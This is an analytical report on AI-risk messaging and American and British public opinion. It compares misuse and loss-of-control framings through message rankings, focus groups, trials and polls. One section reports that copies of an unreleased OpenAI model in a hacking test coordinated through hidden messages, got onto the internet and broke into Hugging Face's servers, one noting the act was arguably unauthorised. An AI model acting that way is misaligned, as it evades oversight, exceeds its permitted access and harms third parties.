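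If a filter makes people trust AI companies more, that trust might reduce support for rules, but survey results on this link are mixed. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), using American data from 2023, found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions such as slowing development. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and agreement that AI requires regulation. The different questions may explain the different results, since a person who trusts companies can favour some regulation and still oppose a ban.

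### Whether people stop after one step

A related idea, single-action bias, is that people who take one step against a danger feel less worried and don't take another. Weber gave the example of radiologists who find one abnormality in an X-ray and stop looking for others. She also cited farmers who were less likely to irrigate or insure their crops if they could store grain, though these farmers may simply have needed less additional protection.

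Research on floods gives conflicting results. *Values, Bias, and Stressors Affect Intentions to Adapt to Coastal Flood Risk* (2019) examined New York neighbourhoods that Hurricane Sandy had hit. Homeowners who had already taken a modest protective measure had 66% lower odds of planning to buy insurance, which would reduce an even chance to about 25%. Noll, Filatova and Need (2022), in *One and done?*, surveyed 4,688 people in the United States, China, Indonesia and the Netherlands about structural changes to their homes. People who had already made some changes were more likely to intend others, once the researchers accounted for their remaining plans. This may be partly because builders can often do several such jobs together.

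Researchers did not randomly assign the first step in these flood surveys, so differences between households could explain both results. In the carbon tax experiments, researchers did randomise the order, and considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, although it should have if people simply wanted to stop after one action.

Small personal actions don't seem to reduce support for policies much either. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined experiments that encouraged people to do one thing for the environment, and found an average effect on policy support of −0.01 standard deviations, which is practically zero. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) still advises campaigners to be accurate about how much an action achieves and to present it as a step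 towards a larger goal. A speaker could likewise describe filters as one part of making AI safe.

Single-action bias therefore gives little reason to expect that voters who support filters will reject limits on training. False hope about what filters can do is a more plausible cause of complacency, and researchers could test it directly.

### An experiment on complacency

Researchers could randomly assign people to four groups. The first would read something unrelated to AI. The second would read a message about terrorists seeking help from a chatbot. The third would read the same message, followed by news of a filter that reliably blocks such requests. The fourth would read all of this and also learn that the filter cannot stop an AI system from pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. Researchers could add neutral paragraphs to make the three AI texts equally long, and the news about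 the filter should be true.

All participants would then say whether they support mandatory alignment tests before release, legal limits on training very capable models, and mandatory filters. Researchers should ask about these in random order, because the carbon tax experiments suggest that hearing about an easy remedy first can affect people's answers.

Comparing the first two groups would show whether a misuse message by itself reduces support for alignment tests or limits on training. Comparing the second and third would show whether news of the filter reduces it. If that news lowered support only for compulsory filters, people might reasonably think that companies had already done what the rule would require. A fall in support for alignment tests or limits on training would be evidence of the complacency that critics fear. If support recovered in the fourth group, campaigners could mention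 filters without losing support, as long as they explained what filters don't cover.

The survey should also ask whether people think companies are already solving the problem and whether regulation is feasible. Otherwise, two opposite reactions could cancel out unnoticed, as they may have done in the Walmart study. To measure attention as well as approval, researchers could ask which policy legislators should take up first. A person might support all three policies but put limits on training last after reading about terrorists.

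With about 1,570 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference in support between two groups would be about 3.5 percentage points. Finding no difference would therefore rule out a large drop in support for limits on training, but not a drop of 2 or 3 points. With more groups, researchers could also vary whether one company or the whole industry has adopted the filter, since Malhotra and colleagues found the most crowding out when every company took part. Ideally, some of the participants would be officials.

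## Message rankings and focus groups

Campaign groups rarely have the time or money for experiments like these, so they more often ask people to choose between short messages or watch a few participants react to a script. In a ranking by the Seismic Foundation and its partners, messages about jobs and children did best, those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. In focus groups the following summer, conservatives and liberals both took catastrophic risks seriously after a script led up to them with everyday problems and a real incident. Both results favour starting with something familiar, but bioweapons were not among the most effective familiar subjects.

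### Choosing the best and worst of four

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which AI risk messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They had written 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

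Their method, maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages instead of rating them. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. This avoids a common problem with ratings, where many people give nearly everything a high mark.

Respondents saw 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 messages in total, so each of the 18 appeared about 3,540 times. The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people chose it as best, subtract the number of times they chose it as worst, divide by the number of times it appeared and multiply by 100. Scores can range from −100, if everyone always chose the message as worst, to +100, if everyone always chose it as best. The counts in this table are invented.

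| Message | Times shown | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,540 | 1,240 | 530 | +20 |
| B | 3,540 | 885 | 885 | 0 |
| C | 3,540 | 600 | 1,310 | −20 |

Trippenbach and colleagues say an average of zero means that people picked the statements as best and worst almost equally often. That description fits this formula, but it would also fit the statistical models researchers often use for such data, which account for which messages appeared together.

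With so many choices, chance has little effect on any one message's score. The margin of error would be about 2 to 4 points, depending on how consistently each person chose. The AI Impacts polls, in which about 45 people read each argument, were far less precise.

### Jobs first, existential risk last

| Theme | Overall result | Groups that responded relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | People aged 65 and over with adult children |
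| Children | Also high, with the least variation between messages | The same older group; women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters; the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often picked as least persuasive | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often picked as least persuasive, largely because of one message | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six |

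Of these messages, the weapons ones are closest to a misuse message and the existential-risk ones to a loss-of-control message. If they are fair proxies, misuse messages did better than loss-of-control messages. But the match is rough, because extinction could have causes other than loss of control, such as an engineered plague. A message that explains how an AI system might hide an unintended aim from its testers could do better or worse than one that warns of extinction.

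The ranking also reflects the timing of the survey, which ran in autumn 2025. The authors think inflation and living costs probably helped the jobs messages, and worries about global security probably helped the weapons messages. They point out that the survey ran just before Netflix released *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear missile heading for the United States. It also ran nine months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

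The paper's abstract states the result too strongly. It calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the body of the paper says it was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth for the youngest adults. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a proposal for a British organisation that would help people talk about AI safety, repeats the stronger claim that existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

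If about 125 of the respondents were aged 18 to 24, roughly that group's share of American adults, the margin of error on each theme's score in the group would be between 4 and 12 points. Fourth place could therefore be due to chance. The study doesn't prove that students won't listen to a campaigner who talks about extinction.

A message that ranks well may not lead people to act either. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw a threat to their own job as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. This is a problem for the top-ranked theme, since the argument that everyday harms create "policy demand" depends on people putting pressure on politicians.

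### How a message can lose the ranking and still persuade

Maximum difference scaling shows only how messages compare with each other. Respondents choose one best and one worst message in every question, so the scores always average about zero, however persuasive the messages are as a set. Suppose a message about jobs would raise support for regulation by 6 percentage points and a message about extinction would raise it by 4. If everyone who saw both found the jobs message more compelling, the extinction message would rank below it every time, even though its effect is two thirds as large.

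The reverse is possible too. If none of the 18 messages changed anybody's mind, one would still come first.

The Harvard event where Nate Soares spoke shows how message rankings can differ from measured changes in opinion. Kestin and Soares report that the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from AI, if its development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70% after a talk of the kind that finished last in the ranking. The event had no control group, and nobody asked attendees whether they would have preferred a talk about jobs.

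An average score can also hide a minority of enthusiasts. Message B in the table scores zero because equal numbers of people chose it as best and worst. It would score the same if hardly anyone chose it as either, or if half the public loved it and half hated it. A campaigner who needs 10,000 letters to legislators might do better with a message that a few people find compelling than with one that most people mildly prefer.

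The wording of individual messages also matters. The lowest-scoring mental health message read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." The other two messages on that theme averaged zero. If the therapist message had scored −30, it would have lowered the theme's average to −10. Dropping it might have moved mental health up the table.

The existential-risk theme also had only three messages, so one or two poor ones could have lowered its result in a similar way. The 3,540 appearances make each message's score precise, but three messages aren't a good sample of everything a speaker could say about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its tactic, such as describing a risk, appealing to consensus or telling a story. This makes unlucky wording a less likely explanation, though they acknowledge they could test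 only a few of the possible messages.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* draws on the experiment with stories about individual victims and suggests how a speaker could make loss of control easier to picture. In one well-known thought experiment, an AI is asked to copy a strawberry down to its cells, and listeners may not see why that would be dangerous. The post recommends instead an example in which AI systems earn money and use it to rent more hardware, until there are billions of them. The therapist message failed, however, even though it was also vivid.

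A ranking also depends on which themes are tested. Authoritarian control was among the three most worrying problems with AI in the Clearer Thinking survey, but it was not one of the six themes in the Seismic test. A message about a government using AI to watch its citizens might have ranked above the weapons messages, or even the ones about jobs.

### Who responded to weapons messages

The results by group in the table offer some support for tailoring. Trippenbach and colleagues say the weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which they attribute to these groups' concern with security. A campaigner might reasonably conclude that older conservatives should hear about bioweapons.

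But a theme can be more popular with Trump voters than with anyone else and still not be their favourite. Suppose weapons messages scored +10 among Trump voters and −5 among everyone else, while jobs messages scored +20 with both groups. Trump voters would be the best audience for the weapons messages, but jobs messages would still work better on them. The oldest respondents in fact showed the strongest engagement with jobs and children, and the authors say that themes of this kind beat the others however they were framed. Their evidence on weapons therefore doesn't show that tailoring would beat the best single message.

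Demographic groups are also a poor proxy for what people fear, since some Trump voters worry mainly about their children and some Democrats about terrorists. The paper doesn't compare the message choices of respondents who already feared terrorism with those of respondents who didn't.

The paper also uses a survey to find suitable audiences. In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents placed themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements, and Seismic used statistical software to sort them into 20 segments by their answers. The paper recommends two segments as easy to mobilise. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites" worry about AI mostly in connection with work. The "World Guardians" worry more about society, and 57% of them are concerned about AI making decisions in warfare.

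This approach is closer to tailoring because it starts with people's stated worries. But the 15 questions and the message test come from different surveys, so the claim that these segments are especially receptive is based on their stated concerns, awareness of AI, and habit of voting and signing petitions.

### A British trial with a petition

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, planned to measure action more directly. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal, the group proposed giving people messages about different harms, including job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk. It would then measure what they intended to do and whether they signed a petition or joined a campaign.

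According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, a trial in March 2026 randomly assigned messages to 3,467 British adults. Messages about environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, compared with 58 for job losses, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for human extinction. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

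In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng describes what appears to be the same trial and adds that AI-enabled warfare resonated better than extinction. Warfare is a deliberate use of AI to do harm, so this is the nearest thing so far to a randomised comparison between a misuse message and an extinction message. The misuse message did better, as it did in the American ranking, though this trial took place in another country and used a different method.

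The top harm scores exactly 100, which suggests that the index measures each harm against the most effective one. Extinction's score of 14 would then mean that it did much worse than the environment, not that only 14% of people were willing to act. The essay also gives the petition figure for all participants together, so it doesn't show whether those who read about warfare signed more often than those who read about extinction. If the trial kept the eight groups in the proposal, each had about 430 people. With a quarter of them signing, a difference of less than about 6 percentage points between two groups could easily be due to chance.

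People may also sign a petition for different reasons. Someone angry about a data centre's water use may sign a petition for AI regulation with water in mind.

The essay claims that real-world campaigns follow the same pattern. In February 2026, about 300 people came to a London protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk. In the same period, a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project was abandoned. But signing a petition takes less effort than travelling to a march. The town's residents also opposed one building that a local body could reject, whereas no single official can grant what PauseAI wants.

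The FrameWorks Institute's experiments measured support for policies, but their messages were about how AI works and the bias in it. The results can show only whether a frame increases support for rules against biased systems, not whether warning about terrorists increases support for regulation more than warning about AI escaping human control.

### From everyday problems to catastrophe

Ranking single sentences cannot test whether a stepped message holds a listener's attention through several stages. Engagious, an American research firm, tested longer scripts on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in two rounds of sessions, on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026. The sessions were dial tests, in which participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of the message, and a moderator then asks them about it.

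The firm recommends a script in four parts:

1. Present problems, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. Emerging problems, with the story of OpenAI's models escaping their test environment and hacking Hugging Face.
3. Future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe, people use it to gain control over others, and finally AI threatens humans by itself.
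4. Remedies, which the script presents as necessary because AI companies are not taking safety seriously.

The third part moves from misuse to loss of control, as a campaigner who starts with terrorism might. But by then listeners have heard a real example of AI systems acting in ways nobody intended, so the script doesn't test whether bioweapons are a good opening subject.

Participants heard six proposals. The US Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, companies would have to report incidents, and each company would need a "kill switch" to turn its AI off in a crisis. The government would tighten export controls on AI chips. States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centres.

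In the first round, participants supported these policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. This suggests that a listener doesn't have to believe in loss of control to favour a kill switch or incident reports. A parent who worries about chatbots, for example, may see why it should be possible to switch one off.

It also makes the policy results poor evidence for the third part of the script. If people already supported the proposals without fearing a catastrophe, making catastrophe plausible may have added little support. It could still have affected how strongly they felt, or whether they would support more burdensome measures. The six proposals did not include legal limits on training very capable models, which a listener who mainly wants safer chatbots would have less reason to accept.

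Agreement with the proposals didn't extend to regulation in general. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy, so they accepted government rules only grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that officials would enforce them competently. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Speakers may therefore need to explain who would enforce a proposed rule, whichever danger they describe.

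Conservatives were more worried than liberals about other countries getting chips and using them against the United States, and some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unconstrained. Holden Karnofsky warns about this kind of reaction, but most of these men favoured a binding international agreement, so worry about a rival did not necessarily lead to a wish to race in this small group.

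### Company leaders and a real incident

The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to make future catastrophes believable. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. After more details of the attack on Hugging Face came out between the rounds, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the attack.

The firm describes the effect as sizable. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible. This result fits Trippenbach and colleagues' argument that people struggle to take loss of control seriously because they have never experienced anything like it. It also suggests that the weakness they found in existential-risk messages may depend partly on whether a speaker can point to a real incident.

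The story also reminded participants of films and television, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such associations make an AI takeover seem like a superhero plot instead of a serious policy issue. The films didn't have that effect in the August sessions, perhaps because the script acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood and then described a real event.

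That admission was new in August, so it may explain part of the improvement. Engagious also replaced the July script's claim that AI was making people "dumber", which participants didn't accept about themselves, with the claim that it was "dehumanizing", which scored much better. Listeners who agree with the first part of a script may be more patient with the rest. The firm therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the incident, from dropping the executives or from better writing elsewhere.

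The participants may have differed between the rounds too. Engagious doesn't give the dial scores or group sizes, and it didn't assign people to the two scripts at random. People in focus groups also hear each other's reactions, so one horrified participant can influence the rest of the group.

Participants also heard an opposing script that promised great advances in health, food production and the economy. They found many of its claims hard to believe. This is mildly encouraging for campaigners, but an industry lobbyist might make arguments that are harder to dismiss, such as talking about jobs in the listener's district or pointing out that Hugging Face noticed the intruder.

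### Whether the order matters

Engagious began with the hypothesis that a speaker should win credibility by talking about listeners' current worries, then use it to introduce catastrophic risks. The July result counts against the simplest version of this idea, because the script seems to have followed that order already and conservatives still didn't believe the part about catastrophe. Agreement about jobs and children did not extend to catastrophic risks until the script included evidence for them.

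The firm doesn't report a session that began with the Hugging Face incident or with extinction, so nobody can say whether opening with everyday problems helped. The incident might have been just as effective if people had heard it first, and a listener with only ten minutes might even remember it better that way. Finding out would require an experiment that gives different people the same paragraphs in different orders, with and without the incident.

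*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* suggests another starting point, a parent's worry about AI companions. The parent may learn why developers cannot make these companions completely safe for children, and then see what the same unreliability could mean in more powerful systems. This has an advantage over starting with terrorists, because a chatbot that harms a child against its developer's wishes is already an example of misalignment. The essay presents the idea as a bet, and none of the Social Change Lab results it reports test it.

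A British dial test suggests what the last part of a stepped message should contain. *UK Compass* reports that the strongest of five policy messages named who was responsible, the choice they were making, what was at stake and what should be done. Loss of control is harder to present this way because it has no villain. But the speaker can still name the company that decided to train or release a system, just as Engagious' script blames AI companies for neglecting safety. Listeners can then hold somebody to account without having to imagine a malicious machine.

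### Messages that people choose because they test well

Most people who run these tests have a reason to want a particular result. Seismic wants to mobilise the public, and its paper uses the ranking to support a strategy it argues for from the first page. One author works for Blue State, a communications agency, and another for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that publishes on AI policy. These interests don't make the ranking wrong, and the method leaves little room to adjust the answers afterwards, but the authors had plenty of freedom when they chose the themes and wrote the messages.

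Ng objects to message testing itself. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, although he strongly disagrees with them. He distrusts organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn it against AI. When he hears an argument against AI, he considers whether the speaker has held that position consistently or is promoting whichever concern seems likely to work at the moment. He has his own position to defend, since he wants faster AI development and supports a federal law that would override state limits on it.

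Some campaigners would still fail his test, such as one who spent 2023 warning about extinction, switched to data centres when the polling changed and doesn't much care about electricity bills. A lobbyist could easily show a legislator that campaigner's old speeches. A speaker who uses Engagious' script is safer, because the script gets to AI's threat to humanity within the same talk. But that speaker also has to be prepared to answer questions about jobs and data centres, and to care what happens to the people who ask them.

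## Opinion polls, before and after loss of control became news

Pollsters usually ask people about AI without showing them a message first, so their results indicate what listeners already fear. In September 2026, more Americans worried about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting by itself, but most were also concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Nearly all wanted rules for AI. Pollsters asked only a few questions both before and after the July attack on Hugging Face. The answers give no clear sign that the attack changed public opinion, and none of the questions was about loss of control.

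### People using AI, or AI acting by itself

The most direct question comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey from the end of September. Interviewers asked Americans which worried them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that they expected no harm to humanity.

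A speaker who addresses the whole country and can describe only one danger might therefore choose misuse. But people who rank misuse first may also fear loss of control. In the same survey, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Only 33% chose AI agents, so at least 40% of Americans had this concern without choosing agents. That 40% could include at most 14% who expected no harm or had no opinion, which leaves at least a quarter of Americans who put misuse first and also worried about survival.

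Some of that quarter may have been thinking of an engineered plague, because the question about survival didn't specify how AI would threaten it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a September poll with a clearer question, in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Evidently, most listeners don't find loss of control too strange to worry about.

The 52% who chose misuse don't all fear the same people either, since "humans" could mean swindlers, hackers, employers or governments. Six months earlier, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 51% of Americans opposed the military using AI to select targets. Opposition was 69% among adults born from 1997 on, but 32% among those born before 1946. A young person who distrusts the army and an old one who fears terrorists could both choose "humans", yet a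 message about bioweapons might suit only the older one.

The question also measures fear, not persuasion, and a message may move people more on the danger they have thought about less.

### Why approval of regulation has little room to rise

Gallup found that 97% of Americans think AI safety and security should be subject to rules. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 91% said it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. Asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, 86% were in favor and 9% were opposed.

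No message can raise approval much when it is already this high, which researchers call a ceiling effect. If a message won over a quarter of the people who don't yet support independent standards, support would rise by 3.5 points, from 86% to 89.5%. In the same survey, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety. If the message also won over a quarter of the people who didn't choose that option, the 30% would rise by 17.5 points, to 47.5%. The message would be equally persuasive in both cases, but a researcher who asked only about standards might decide that it hardly worked.

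A ceiling can also hide the difference between two messages. If a misuse message raised support for standards to 89% and a loss-of-control message raised it to 88%, a typical survey couldn't detect that gap. One message might still do far more to make people care about the issue or support a stricter rule.

The salience of AI as an issue has the most room to rise. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% expected extinction but did not name AI as a top issue, about 2% expected extinction and did name it. So about 7% of the voters who expected extinction (2 ÷ 27) treated AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73).

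Voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than others to make AI a priority. The title's claim that they "don't care" goes too far, since a voter who could pick only two issues may still care about a third, or may doubt that any politician can prevent extinction. But the result gives campaigners reason to doubt that anyone who accepts the danger will act on it. The survey has no matching figure for voters who fear that terrorists will use AI, so it doesn't show that a message about misuse would do more to make AI a priority.

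Some poll questions make AI look much more important to voters. The headline finding of Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) is that 71% of voters prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Preferring such a candidate is a weaker sign that AI matters to a voter than naming it as one of their top two issues.

A message might also strengthen mild opinions. In September, 38% of Americans were very concerned about human survival and 35% were somewhat concerned, so many people could move from somewhat to very concerned without changing the 73% total. Speakers also have another reason to explain who would enforce a rule. According to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

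### Whether Americans already fear AI bioweapons

Anyone who opens a message about AI risk with bioweapons or extremists assumes that listeners already fear them. Polls about AI provide little evidence on whether they do, or whether people who fear terrorism connect it with AI.

Few poll questions name biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons. One that does is in Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll for a campaign group. Pollsters asked 2,000 adults whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, such as developing these weapons or blackmailing users. Of those asked, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure.

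This question makes the danger seem more familiar to people than it is, because the wording supplies examples. Someone who had never thought about bioweapons could agree on hearing the word. Someone else might agree because of blackmail, which could mean an AI system blackmailing a user by itself. The 63% therefore includes people with quite different fears.

Even so, the public was less likely to agree with this broad claim than national security experts were to agree with a much narrower one. In the survey that Bettelheim and Owens cite, 70% of the experts thought AI was increasing the risk of bioweapons or soon would. The comparison is rough because the groups answered different questions about a year apart, and experts who agree to take part in such a survey may be unusually worried. But the lower public figure fits the American message ranking, in which messages about weapons of mass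 destruction did only moderately well.

Polls give much better evidence of other fears. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans in two rounds how AI would affect 13 areas of life over the next ten years. They were most pessimistic about privacy and data security, where 69% expected a negative effect, compared with 61% for children's safety online and 58% for jobs. The list didn't include terrorism or weapons, so we don't know where they would have ranked. A campaigner who wants to use a fear that polls have documented would have to start with privacy, children's safety or jobs.

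### Party and age as guides to fear

Party affiliation seems to predict reactions to security better than reactions to loss of control. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. The table shows their support for several measures.

| Measure | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI to adversaries | 61% | 72% |
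| National-security testing of the most capable models | 56% | 65% |
| Cybersecurity requirements for AI developers | 65% | 71% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 72% | 72% |
| Action by Congress on the risk of losing control of AI | 87% | 82% |

Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of all three security measures. But they supported general safety testing more than national-security testing, by 72% to 65%. Among all voters the gap was wider, at 71% to 59%. The two proposals differed in other ways, and some people may dislike security agencies inspecting companies. Still, most voters supported testing without a national-security reason, and giving them one may not help.

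Age is even less reliable. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found the opposite when it asked about AI's effect on the country, with 47% of people under 30 expecting harm, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, the shares who were at least somewhat concerned were similar, at 78% of the youngest generation and 82% of baby boomers.

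Different questions and samples probably explain much of the disagreement between surveys about age. Young people may be excited about using AI themselves but gloomy about its effect on the country. A campaigner who used one survey to decide which message suits older people and which suits students might have decided the opposite using another. None of these age comparisons separates misuse from loss of control.

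### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

Before July 2026, when pollsters asked about AI escaping control, most people knew of the idea only from fiction. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident that changed this. During a hacking test, the company had given its models fewer safeguards than it uses for the public. An internal research model that OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible for the incident.

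Many copies of this model were supposed to work alone on separate test problems, but they found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet and began looking for answers in other companies' systems. Over several days in July they broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. One of them noted in its reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised. Most already had the correct answers but wrongly believed that the test also checked how they had found them, and the attack did not improve their scores.

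Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. It had already gone to the police but did not yet know that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company admitted its role two days later. In late May, one of its teams had seen models exchanging messages and using the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realise how significant this was.

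OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" and said that AI agents could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed", which is close to a definition of the danger in a loss-of-control message. But the immediate damage was small, and people could draw other lessons from the attack. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said it proved that AI safety needs openness and broad access to AI for defenders. Listeners persuaded by Delangue might oppose limits on powerful models, while others might see an ordinary hack and want better passwords.

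### The same questions before and after

To find out whether the incident changed opinion, pollsters must have asked similar people the same question, in the same way, before and after it. The table shows the closest available comparisons.

| Pollster and answer | Earlier result | Later result | Did the incident become public in between? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | No |
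| Quinnipiac University Poll: the same answer | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Yes |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) | No |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: oppose new data centres nearby | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) | No |

Only one comparison covers the periods before and after the incident, and the result barely changed. The March survey had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September survey's margin was similar, the margin for the change between them is about 4.7 points, so the true change could range from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. A rise as large as the previous year's 11 points is therefore unlikely.

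But that question is a poor test of the incident's effect, because a person might come to fear AI escaping control and still find that it does more good than harm in daily life, by helping with homework or drafting emails.

In the March survey, 80% of Americans were concerned about AI, and in September 73% were concerned about its threat to human survival. The difference between these figures doesn't measure a change in concern, because the September question was about a much more specific danger.

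The Annenberg researchers finished their second round of interviews on 19 July, two days before OpenAI said its models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. A few people may have read about the attack by then, but they couldn't have known that AI systems had escaped from a test, so both rounds are a baseline. The small rise in support for more regulation could be chance, but the rise in opposition to data centres was much too large for that. Opinions about AI can evidently change within four months without news of an escape.

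These interviews would be especially useful for a later comparison because 1,241 people took part in both rounds. If the researchers interviewed the same people again, they could see how each person's answers had changed. However, they would need to add a question about loss of control, and could no longer find out how people would have answered it before July.

Comparing polls on the pace of AI development can mislead when they don't repeat the same question with a similar sample. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults held that view in a late September survey by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In January, 60% of registered voters had told Fox News that the use of AI was moving too quickly. In May, 71% of Americans told YouGov that development was moving too fast, according to Tech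 Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The September figure is 4 points higher than January's and 7 points lower than May's, but the pollsters used different samples and wording, so neither difference is evidence of a real change.

The AP-NORC survey's closest question to loss of control was about government priorities. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, with little difference between the parties. But opinion may have been much the same before July. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 84% of voters agreed that the risk of losing control of AI was serious and that Congress should make sure it was addressed, so agreement could have risen by at most 16 points after the incident.

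Many people also hadn't heard of the incident, including most participants in Engagious' August sessions. A story can strongly affect the people who hear it and still barely change a national poll. If a tenth of the public heard the story and 20% of those people changed their answer, the national figure would move by only 2 points.

### Other news from the same months

Even a clear change between March and September would be hard to attribute to the Hugging Face incident. On 20 July, the day before OpenAI admitted its role in that incident, OpenAI described a separate one in which an unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted on a public website. In September Anthropic disclosed its five cases of potential bioweapons misuse, so Americans were hearing about both dangers shortly before or while Quinnipiac asked them which was worse.

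That month the heads of leading AI companies were also calling for a slowdown. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) notes that President Trump objected to the idea because China might gain an advantage. People who dislike Trump may have become keener on a slowdown just because he opposed it. In the AP-NORC survey, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, although the parties agreed on keeping it under human control.

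The midterm election campaign was also under way, and many politicians talked about data centres. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that both candidates for governor of Pennsylvania ran advertisements attacking each other's past support for data centres. A voter who told a pollster in September that AI was moving too fast might have been thinking about electricity bills.

Lawmakers' reactions are also hard to interpret. Two days after OpenAI's admission, members of both parties introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, and cited the attack as an example. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the draft was dated 13 July, before Hugging Face had announced anything. The incident therefore didn't give the sponsors the idea, though it may have helped them attract attention.

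A randomised experiment could show how reading the story affects people, but not how much the incident changed public opinion that summer, which also depends on how many people heard about it.

### How the alternatives change the answer

Support for a strict rule depends heavily on the other options people are given. The table shows four results for pausing or banning the development of more powerful AI. One comes from a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

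| What people considered | Date | Support for a pause or ban |
|---|---|---|
| An immediate pause until developers prove safety (Future of Life Institute) | 2025 | Just under two thirds |
| A temporary ban, or no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | June 2026 | 63% |
| Stopping until safety can be evaluated, slowing down, or two other options (Quinnipiac University Poll) | September 2026 | 30% |
| A temporary ban, or mandatory safety standards (AI Policy Institute) | June 2026 | 21% |

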